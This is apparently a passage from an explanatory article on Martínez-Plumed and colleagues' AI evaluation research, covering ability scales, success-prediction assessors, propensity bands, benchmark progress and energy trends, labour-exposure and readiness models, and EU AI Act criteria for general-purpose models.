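The group's reading of *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) is more open to dispute. That paper found that models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the number of pieces grew, and concluded that the models were not really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to volume, because larger puzzles take many more steps but still demand only a moderate level of reasoning. Their explanation depends on treating length and reasoning as separate demands. Someone who thinks that keeping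 track of a long plan is part of reasoning could accept their ratings and still reject the explanation.

### How size and chain-of-thought affect abilities

The 15 models were OpenAI models, Meta's Llama 3 models and smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model, R1. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models that use chain-of-thought, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 items tested this. The comparison does not isolate the effect of chain-of-thought, because these models also differ from the others in other ways.

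In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest on nearly every scale. Average scores often level off because a model has already solved most of a benchmark. That is less likely to explain the small gains here, because the ability scales have no upper limit.

However, they have few very hard items. On some scales the strongest models solve more than half of the items at level 5, so their estimated abilities are above 5, where there are no items to check them. To fit the curve, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and this assumed point has half the total weight in the fit. Estimates for the strongest models therefore depend partly on this assumption. The group proposes a second rubric that would rate the hardest items from 5 to 10 and above, leaving the existing levels unchanged.

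The shortage of hard items matters more now than when the preprint appeared in March 2025. The most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and much stronger models have since replaced all 15 that were tested. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an overview of the published work, mentions similar gains in reasoning for GPT-5 but does not report its ability levels. The general finding that size helps knowledge and chain-of-thought helps reasoning may well hold for newer models, but the ability levels of the original 15 are mainly of historical interest.

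### Predicting success on new tasks

For each model, the researchers trained a random forest assessor on the 19 ratings of every item. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings (numerical summaries) of the question's text, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they trained to predict success from the text. The table gives the preprint's averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, so lower is better.

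| Test items | Measure | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The published version gives nearly the same AUROC values for the demand-based assessor (0.838, 0.811 and 0.747). On familiar tasks it was no better than the trained Llama model at separating successes from failures, although its probabilities were more accurate. Once GPT-4o had rated the items, training the demand-based assessor took 4 seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama assessor.

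The demand-based assessor had its clearest advantage on benchmarks that the assessors had not seen in training, where the embedding-based one did slightly worse than guessing. Its probabilities also stayed fairly accurate there, which matters for rejection rules. But its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1 and from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues expect better coverage of the possible combinations of demands, and more very hard items, to close most of the gap, but they have not yet tested this.

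Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figure in the preprint is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. AUROC measures how well the assessor ranks successes above failures, not the share of its predictions that are right. Accuracy would also be a poor way to judge an assessor, because one that always predicted success for o1, which solved 84% of the items, would be 84% accurate.

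An assessor using only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 5, had an AUROC of 0.73 on familiar tasks and about 0.70 on new tasks and new benchmarks. Using the 19 ratings instead raises the AUROC by about 0.11 on familiar tasks but only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. An assessor using only atypicality, volume and unguessability scored 0.74 on familiar tasks, so much of what makes success predictable has little to do with any particular ability. The detailed ratings are more useful for explaining failures, since a single difficulty rating cannot show which ability a model lacks.

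### Tying the levels to the world population

A level on these scales is supposed to reflect how rare success would be among people. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people would succeed at each extra level, but this was not checked against human results in the original rubrics. Peter Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) set out to check it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*.

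They define an item's level as

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B is the base of the scale. An item that one person in a thousand could answer is at level 3 with a base of 10 and at level 4.3 with a base of 5. The team estimates a base for each ability so that the same level means the same rarity on every scale.

The human results come from school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS, an open set of cognitive tests, the UK Biobank health study and an earlier reliability benchmark. None of these samples represents the world population. PISA, for example, tests 15-year-olds in school. The researchers therefore give a language model each item, a description of the people tested and their success rate, and ask it to estimate the world population's success rate, considering factors such as age, access to education and how much people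 forget after leaving school.

To check this, the team had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best prompts gave low errors. This is a reasonable test of small adjustments, but it does not validate the last and largest step, from the people in a test sample to all of humanity, because nobody has tested a sample of the whole world. Once the scales were comparable, current AI stood higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is useful to know because a single claim of "human-level" performance would hide the difference.

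### Propensities and the ideal band

A capable system can still fail because of how it tends to behave. *General Scales* left such tendencies, or propensities, for later work. In the forum post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's co-authors called the extension to propensities particularly exciting and suggested that it could help with safety tests.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, gave a mathematical model of propensities, which are what a system tends to do. In the usual model of abilities, having more of one never hurts, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, suppose a system can choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A system that is too cautious would take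 the certain $10, and one that is too willing to take risks would gamble on the $500.

The model therefore multiplies two logistic curves, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the strength of the system's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the "ideal band" in which the system is likely to succeed. The value a sets how steep the curves are, and A scales the result so that the probability is 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers make the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at the limits close to 0.5.

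In the example, the ideal band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a starting steepness of 1, the adjusted formula gives a probability of 1 at a risk aversion of −1, 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at 1 and 0.17 at 2. As the upper limit moves towards infinity, the falling curve stops having an effect and the formula becomes the ordinary one for abilities, so both kinds of property fit in one framework.

The width of the band depends on the item. If a system has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101, even a slight preference for red would lead it to the wrong pot. If the blue pot held $200, the system could prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly.

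The team wrote rubrics from −3 to +3 for four propensities, and GPT-4.1 used them to estimate each item's band:

- preferring red or blue
- avoiding or seeking risk
- extraversion or introversion
- ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one does not know about, or its opposite, prudence

Success on ordinary benchmarks depends mostly on things other than a model's propensities, so the researchers wrote easy questions with three options. Two options appeal to systems with opposite tendencies, and a strongly biased system should never choose the third. The researchers then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated each propensity from the results.

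Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could measure how far the propensities had shifted, and estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This is good evidence that the method can detect a tendency that researchers have deliberately induced, but weaker evidence about the milder tendencies models have by default, or about how much propensities matter on ordinary tasks.

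Martínez-Plumed worked on the broader question of what makes a system safe before he helped develop these scales. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) covers a system's internal features, how its environment affects it and how it affects its environment. Whether people can supervise a system or it can modify itself may matter as much as how capable it is. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and other co-authors distinguished the technique behind a system, such as reinforcement learning, from the kind of artefact it is, such as an agent or a classifier. They found that safety research concentrated on a few of these paradigms, and argued that researchers should specify which techniques and artefacts a given safety problem applies to.

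## Tracking AI progress for researchers and the European Commission

Measuring individual systems does not show how fast AI as a whole is improving, who is improving it or what resources this takes. Researchers usually track the field by plotting the best score on a benchmark over time. Martínez-Plumed has studied what these plots leave out, and while at the Joint Research Centre (JRC) he worked on other indicators for European policymakers.

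### Who sets the records

For *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues collected about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository of AI results. They matched each result to its paper and grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using links beyond co-authorship.

Communities were more likely to improve on the record if they spanned several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on the problem. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) later summarized the study in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, describing the typical record-setters as long-term partnerships between American or Asian universities and companies such as Google or Facebook.

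Large companies also bring computing power, so this does not prove that collaboration itself produces better AI. Persistent communities could do better simply because they make more attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance of setting a record, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of setting at least one.

A plot of records alone leaves out most attempts, because they fall short of the record. Those attempts show which communities keep trying and how far behind they are. Some may also use cheaper or very different methods that turn out to matter later.

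The authors limit their conclusions to the popular machine learning benchmarks they selected. Ott and colleagues studied a much wider set of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing (one abstract of the study gives 1,688). Only 51% had results from three or more points in time, so a benchmark with a long history of competition is unusual.

Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 histories of record scores by shape, covering 654 benchmarks with enough data. In 460 of them the record rose fairly steadily, in 378 it came close to its final value early and then barely moved, and in 241 it stayed flat for a long time before jumping. An early plateau is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving, because it can also mean that researchers have lost interest or that the benchmark has no room left for improvement. In the last case, further gains increasingly come from tuning systems to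 the benchmark's quirks.

### Costs behind a score

Even a rising record may reflect more spending rather than better methods. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, list eight resources that a system may need besides its score:

- data
- knowledge supplied by experts, such as rules or hand-built features
- software
- hardware
- human manipulation, such as labelling, supervising or teaching
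- computation
- network facilities
- time

In the simplest case, the value of a system to a user is

U = B(performance) − Σ C(resource)

Here B is the benefit of the performance and C is the cost of each resource. Users differ in how much they value performance and each resource, so the authors also compare systems without combining these into one number. They use the Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without being worse on another.

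For example, three imaginary systems might each handle 1,000 requests:

| System | Correct answers | Cost | Sets a record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (existing) | 900 | €1 | – |
| B (new) | 905 | €200 | Yes |
| C (new) | 900 | €0.10 | No |

C replaces A on the front because it does the same job for a tenth of the cost. B gives five more correct answers than C for about €200 more, or €40 for each extra answer. B is also on the front because no other system matches its accuracy. But the authors do not count an extension of the front as progress if it lies in a region that no user values. If nobody would pay €40 for one more correct answer, they would not count B as progress, even though its accuracy is a record.

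They also give credit to some systems slightly behind the front. One system may let users balance cost and performance more easily than several separate systems would. Another may use a radically different approach, which could become valuable if the dominant one stalls.

Their main case study is DeepMind's series of Go programs. AlphaGo Zero improved on the first version, AlphaGo Fan, by playing better with less computation and without learning from human games. AlphaZero was not on the front for Go, but they still call it a breakthrough because it also played chess and shogi. This shows a limit of the method, which doesn't account for generality when it compares systems on a single task.

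Gaps in the published data also limit the comparisons. In a second case study, on Atari games, the hardware used was not reported for any of the 20 systems, and the authors had to estimate much of the computation from the type of method.

Generality affects costs as well. Suppose one speech recogniser costs €1 million to build and €100 to adapt to each user, while a more general one costs €3 million to build and €1 per user. The first is cheaper for 10,000 users (€2 million against €3.01 million), but the second is cheaper for 100,000 (€3.1 million against €11 million). AI systems can also burden people outside the company. An automated call centre, for example, may save its owner money by making customers spend more time on the phone.

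### Energy use

Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied this kind of accounting to energy in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021; revised journal version 2023). Inference means running a trained model. A developer trains a model once but may run it millions of times, and the paper cites an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of the costs.

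They gathered data on image classifiers from 2012 to 2021, language models from 2017 onwards and Nvidia chips from 2010 to 2021. To estimate the energy for one input, they divided the number of arithmetic operations a model needs by the number a chip can do per joule. If a new model needs four times as many operations and a new chip is twice as efficient, the energy use doubles.

Record-setting image classifiers came to need far more computation. AlexNet, from 2012, got 56.5% of images right on the ImageNet benchmark and needed 1.42 billion operations per image. The best model in 2021 reached 90.2% but needed 1,040 billion, about 730 times as many. However, EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% in 2019 with 1.40 billion operations, slightly fewer than AlexNet.

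The authors saw the same pattern in language models. A model that sets a record needs a lot of computation, and within a few years another model matches it with much less. Energy use per input therefore grew exponentially for the most advanced models, but much more slowly for people who waited for the efficient versions. Total energy use can still rise. If the energy per input halves and people use AI ten times as much, the total is five times as high.

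These estimates cover a single pass through the model, which is all an image classifier needs. A language model makes roughly one pass for each word or part of a word it writes, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. If one model writes 50 words and another of the same size writes 5,000, the second needs at least about 100 times as much computation. Energy per pass is no longer a good guide to energy per answer. The paper's distinction between record-setters and later efficient models still makes sense, but researchers would now have to measure the energy used to complete a whole task.

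### The labour model

Some of his other tracking work served policymakers more directly. According to the *Publications* page, *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presented a framework for tracking how AI evolves. In 2020, he, Hernández-Orallo and Emilia Gómez of the JRC described the AIcollaboratory, a project to track AI's evolution and impact.

Policymakers also wanted to know which jobs AI might affect. Tolan, Pesole, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues addressed this in *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021). Their model works in four steps:

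1. Describe each occupation by the tasks its workers do.
2. Link each task to the cognitive abilities it requires, from a list of 14.
3. Link each ability to AI benchmarks that test it.
4. Weight the benchmarks by how much research activity they attract, and carry the result back through the abilities and tasks to the occupation.

The 14 abilities fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Abilities |
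|---|---|
| Senses and movement | Visual processing; auditory processing; sensorimotor interaction; navigation |
| Thought and language | Memory; attention and search; planning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; quantitative and logical reasoning |
| Self and other people | Communication; emotion and self-control; understanding other minds and social interaction; judging one's own knowledge and confidence |

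In a simplified example with two abilities, research activity scores 0.6 for comprehension and 0.1 for sensorimotor interaction. A job that depends 80% on comprehension and 20% on sensorimotor interaction would have an exposure of 0.50. With the proportions reversed, the exposure would be 0.20.

The model's main strength is that it links tasks to benchmarks through abilities. There may be no benchmark for handling an insurance complaint, but there are many for comprehension, so researchers can still estimate how exposed the task is to AI. The list of abilities later became the starting point for the rubrics in *General Scales*.

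The main weakness is that the scores measure research activity rather than capability. Researchers may work hard on a problem because AI is still bad at it. They may also lose interest in a benchmark once AI has nearly solved it, so the ability would seem less relevant to jobs just as AI became good at it. A high score therefore shows that researchers are working on abilities a job uses, not that AI can do the job. Even where AI can do the work, employers may not find it worth the cost. *Neglected Dimensions* similarly notes that forecasts of automation can change completely depending on whether they mean automation at a reasonable cost or at any cost.

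### Readiness levels

Technology readiness levels measure more directly how close a technology is to practical use. The scale has nine levels, from a basic principle at level 1 to proven use in the real environment at level 9. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo applied it to AI in a 2020 report for AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service. A revised report followed in 2022, with Martínez-Plumed as first author.

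They added separate ratings for each technology at several degrees of generality, because a single rating can mislead. For example, an app that translates a fixed list of travel phrases could be at level 9 while a system meant to translate any document in any language is still in the laboratory. Someone who heard only that "machine translation is at level 9" might use it for a contract or a medical record. Similarly, a driverless shuttle on one fixed route could be in regular service long before a car that can drive anywhere.

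Ratings like these age quickly, especially for the more general versions of a technology. General-purpose language models now translate, write code and answer questions without a separate system for each job, and the strongest ones came out well after the 2022 revision. The reports' ratings are best read as a record of their time, but the method is still usable if someone keeps the ratings up to date. Even then, level 9 would mean only that a technology works in real use, and readers would not know from the rating how often it fails or on which requests.

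### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act later made generality a legal question by placing obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not specify how general or competent a model must be.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts to work on such questions. Martínez-Plumed co-wrote two of the six resulting reports, which give their authors' opinions and not the Commission's position. The first, by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), is *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. It narrows the 14 abilities to four:

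- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Evaluators would first exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. They would then use the ADeLe items to measure each remaining model's level in the four areas, ideally on scales tied to human success rates. Finally, they would either average the levels and compare the result with a threshold, or count how many areas reach the threshold. The authors suggest requiring about three of the four, because even very capable models can be weak in one area. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

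They tried the method on the 15 models from *General Scales*. With a simple average, the results were:

| Threshold | Models that qualify |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 8: o1, o1-mini, GPT-4o, the two largest Llama models and three DeepSeek models |
| 4.0 | 4: o1, o1-mini and two DeepSeek models |
| 4.5 | 1: o1 |

Two other kinds of average, which penalise weak areas more, give the same lists. The threshold matters far more than the kind of average. Burden and colleagues suggest that 4.0 matches what people intuitively consider general-purpose and give GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o's average in their table is 3.90. Llama-3.1-405B also misses the threshold, at 3.73, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes at 4.13.

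The proposed threshold of 4.0 also looks too high for the Act, though the abilities may be well measured. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal articles, states that models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general, and Llama-3.1-405B fits that description.

### When a modified model counts as new

Companies often adapt existing models, which raises the question of when the result is a new model with obligations of its own. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose judging this by how much the model's behaviour has changed. Their preferred measure adds up the changes in the four ability levels:

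d = Σ |original level − new level|

If a model goes from (4.0, 3.8, 3.5, 4.1) to (4.0, 3.9, 3.5, 4.7), the distance is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The model would count as new if the distance were above some threshold, which they again leave to policymakers. One reason for using a sum is that it handles gradual change well. If two successive modifications raise the same ability, their distances add up to the total change.

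The second option is to compare the two models' answers question by question, correcting for chance agreement. This detects narrower changes but depends heavily on which questions the evaluators choose. The two measures can give different results, because a modified model may get different questions right while its success rate at each level of difficulty stays the same.

The third option is to use a stand-in for the change in ability, such as the modification's cost or the amount of data or computing power it used. This is cheaper than testing but less direct, since some methods change a model far more efficiently than others, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The authors want experiments to test how well each stand-in predicts changes in ability. For example, researchers could store a model's parameters at lower and lower precision and measure its abilities each time.

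None of this would detect a modification that makes a model more reckless without changing its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a profile of propensities, which they leave for future work.

### What the Commission adopted

The Commission did not adopt the ability tests. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials wrote that a precise list of required capabilities was not feasible. They chose a criterion based mainly on computing power:

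| Question | Experts' proposal | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | Levels in four areas of ability | More than 10²³ training operations, and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
| Is a modified model a new one? | Total change in those levels | Modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute |

The criteria are indicative, so generality can still override them. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech would not be general-purpose, despite meeting the first one. For modified models, the Commission, like the experts, wants to cover changes that significantly affect generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It uses computing power as a proxy for such changes, without the experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues had called for. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says the expert work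 informed the guidelines, but the criteria include none of the ability levels or distances.

Computing power is a practical choice for the Commission because a company can estimate it before training begins, without running thousands of test items, and cannot lower the figure by having its model deliberately fail a test. But the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy, and it gets worse as methods improve. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²³ operations using about 3 × 10²¹, well below the threshold. The one-third rule has a similar problem, because a small but efficient modification could change a model's behaviour substantially. The Commission expected few modifications to meet that rule at first.

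The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), the rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026. In the guidelines, the Commission promised to keep looking for other ways to assess generality and capabilities, and said it may take benchmarks into account.
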